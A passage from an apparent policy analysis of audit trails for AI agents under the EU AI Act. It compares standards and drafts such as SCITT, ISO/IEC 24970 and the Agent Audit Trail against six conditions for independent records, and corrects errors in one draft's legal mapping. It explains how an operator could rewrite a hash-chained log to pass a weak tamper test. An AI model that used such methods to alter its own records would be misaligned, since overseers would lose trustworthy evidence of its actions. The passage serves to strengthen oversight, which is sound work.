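- any attestation or risk information that influenced the decision
- any later revocation or corrective measure, with its cause

This is a better starting point than Article 12 for linking an action to a person's authority. But without the missing arguments, such as an email's recipient, an auditor may be unable to tell whether an action broke a rule. "Tamper-evident" also doesn't specify whose tampering the records must reveal.

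The IETF's SCITT architecture for transparency logs covers part of what AIMS leaves unspecified, but it does not require an agent's operator to register anything. A contract or law would have to impose that requirement. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also calls for protection against tampering, but makes the deployer responsible for it.

### Errors in the Agent Audit Trail's legal mapping

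Sharif's Agent Audit Trail draft recommends a separate recorder for better-authenticated agents. It also includes a guide to the laws and standards the draft is meant to satisfy, but several entries are out of date or wrong.

| Sharif's draft, August 2026 | Law or standard |
|---|---|
| The Act applies in full from 2 August 2026 | High-risk logging starts on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 12(2) requires logging to conform to recognised standards | Article 12(2) lists the purposes of logging and mentions no standards |
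| Article 12(1) contains the six-month minimum | The minimum is in Articles 19 and 26 |
| Article 12(1)(c) requires the period of each use | Article 12(3) requires it, only for remote biometric identification |
| Article 72 concerns reporting | Article 72 concerns monitoring after sale, and Article 73 covers incident reports |
| ISO/IEC 24970 concerns life-cycle processes | It concerns logging |
| prEN 18229-1 concerns transparency | It concerns logging |

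The wrong start date does little harm, since an operator that relied on it would only prepare too early. The descriptions of the two standards are a bigger problem. Sharif states that hash chaining meets the record integrity requirements of prEN 18229-1, but misidentifies the standard's subject. An operator should not treat that claim as evidence of compliance, particularly since the standard's requirements may still change.

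Sharif recommends a 12-month retention period for high-risk systems, which is twice the legal minimum. The longer period is sensible, but the law does not require it.

### The instruments against the six conditions

The table compares these instruments with the six conditions for an independent trail. "Partial" means an instrument covers only part of a condition. "Not public" means the freely available text does not make clear whether the instrument covers the condition.

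| Instrument | Force | Separate writer | Contents and links | Completeness test | Outside evidence of alteration | Proof of origin | Independent auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Binding from December 2027 | Absent | Required, by purpose | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| prEN 18229-1 | Voluntary draft | Not public | Required | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
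| ISO/IEC 24970 | Voluntary | Not public | Required | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Voluntary | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required |
| AIMS draft | Voluntary draft | Absent | Required | Absent | Partial | Absent | Absent |
| SCITT | Voluntary standard | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required | Partial | Absent |
| Agent Audit Trail | Voluntary draft | Recommended | Required | Absent | Recommended | Partial | Absent |
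| Singapore Consensus, logging duties | Voluntary | Absent | Recommended | Absent | Partial | Absent | Absent |

The entry for the Act leaves out the AI Office's power to appoint auditors, because that power does not mean that every agent gets an outside audit. SCITT's "required" applies only to operators that choose to use SCITT. Its signatures identify who submitted a statement but do not show which software produced the underlying record. Sharif's signatures are optional.

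Nearly all laws, standards and drafts on records cover what the records contain, but none is known to require an auditor to compare them with records held by a counterpart, such as a bank or an email provider. This omission is serious because Zhao proves that better protection of the operator's own entries cannot make up for it. Such a comparison may also be the hardest condition to put into a general law, because the right counterpart varies from agent to agent.

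### Mandating techniques or outcomes

Legislators could require particular techniques, such as signed records and hourly checkpoints. They could also state only the result they want, as the Act does, and leave the methods to companies and standards bodies.

With a specific rule, companies know what to build and auditors can use the same software everywhere. Sharif complains that vendors' proprietary formats make it impossible to audit across systems. The AI Act, by contrast, specifies only outcomes, and its standards came late. Companies therefore faced legal duties without agreed methods for meeting them, and the EU postponed the main start date by sixteen months. According to a Help Net Security article, companies that wait for the standards may have to rebuild their logging under pressure.

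A vaguely worded requirement can also be easy to meet on paper. An operator could claim that almost any detailed log provides "traceability", and an auditor would have trouble proving otherwise.

But many of the specific methods are too new to put into law. The first version of Sharif's draft accepted logs written entirely after the event. Sharif corrected this weakness after comments from people who had implemented the format. A law that copied the first version would have made the weaker rule compulsory, and amending a law takes much longer than revising a draft. Doğru's procedure for comparing records has only one implementation, at one site. FlashProve, a method for proving which model produced a reply, appeared only in November 2026.

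The cost of a mandate would also depend heavily on the technique. Hashing, signing and having a client keep a daily checkpoint cost almost nothing, but attestation needs particular hardware, and proofs of inference multiply computing time. Requiring all of these for every high-risk agent could drive out smaller companies without much improving the records of agents whose actions a bank or customer can already confirm.

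ETSI's *Require tamper-evident audit logs for administrative actions affecting managed assets* is a proposal for another European draft standard, EN 304 621. It names a required property and offers a technique as an example. Products would need an integrity mechanism such as a "hash-chain or equivalent", and would pass if their checks detected tampering.

The rule leaves room for better methods, but its test is too easy. A hash chain held by the operator passes if the tester changes one entry, but fails if the tester also recomputes the later hashes, as a dishonest operator would. The rule has to specify who might tamper with the log and what they control.

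A better rule for high-risk agents might require that someone outside the operator's control be able to prove any change the operator makes to a record more than a day old. The operator could comply by having a client store checkpoints, or by using a transparency log or a countersigning witness. An auditor could test compliance by having someone with all the operator's keys rewrite a copy of the log and try to pass it off as the original. The rule would not prescribe a file format, signature scheme or vendor.

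A similar rule could cover completeness. For each type of consequential action, the operator would have to name an outside party with a matching record and authorise that party to release it to an auditor, or disclose that no such party exists. This rule would cost more than outside checkpoints, because banks, email providers and other services would need to keep and export records in a usable form. It would also spread personal data more widely unless those parties kept only the fields needed for the comparison.

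Attestation and proofs of inference are better left optional for now, except where a false record could do grave harm and no outsider could contradict it. Outside checkpoints are cheap and mature enough to require for high-risk agents, with the operator choosing the form. The Commission could recommend them in its guidelines on Article 12 without another amendment, but a company that refused could still argue in court that the article does not require them.
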